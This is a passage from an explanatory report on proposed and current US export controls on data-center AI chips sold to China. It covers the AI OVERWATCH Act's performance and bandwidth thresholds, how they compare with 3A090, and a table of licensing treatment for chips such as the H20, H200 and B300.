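Congress could go further. Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defense bill in July 2026, as reported in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Under U.S. Senate's *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text*, the controls would cover any chip with one of these:

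- a TPP of 4800 or more;
- a TPP of 2400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more;
- a TPP of 1600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more;
- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more, or a sum of 1,700 or more.

For data-center chips, the first three conditions cover exactly the same chips as paragraphs .a and .b of 3A090 combined. The bill omits the 5.92 density cutoff because it does not separate the strict class from the middle band. The fourth condition uses the same three numbers that Intel reportedly gave its customers in April 2025. It would write the limits from the letters into law, and it is the only one of the four that the H20 meets. The L20 meets none of them. An earlier House version excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so it would not cover gaming cards.

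The bill would also make the numbers harder to change. BIS can now revise 3A090 at any time, but under S. 4456 it could not adjust the bill's definition until 24 months after Congress receives a national AI strategy that the bill requires. An amendment the U.S. House of Representatives published in June has the same waiting period. Nvidia's 16-bit speeds would more than double in 24 months at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

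In addition to the existing cutoffs, the bill sets a higher TPP threshold for a second group of chips, "restricted integrated circuits", according to PolicyRisk. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, presumably by using this higher threshold. Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, which could include the H200. On December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the final defense package, but Congress had not yet passed it.

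### The rules in force in December 2026

A company that wants to sell a data-center chip to an ordinary commercial buyer in China therefore faces these rules as of December 5, 2026:

| Chip | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 3A090 cutoffs, with modest bandwidth | L20 | no license under 3A090 |
| Below the 3A090 cutoffs, with bandwidth like the H20's | H20 | license, if BIS has sent the company a letter |
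| In paragraph .b | L40 | notification |
| In paragraph .a, below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | H200, MI325X | license, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| In paragraph .a, at or above either limit | B300 | license, presumption of denial |

The second row is the least certain for anyone outside the companies concerned. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS has not added the bandwidth limits to the control list. Two companies could therefore face different requirements for chips with identical specifications.
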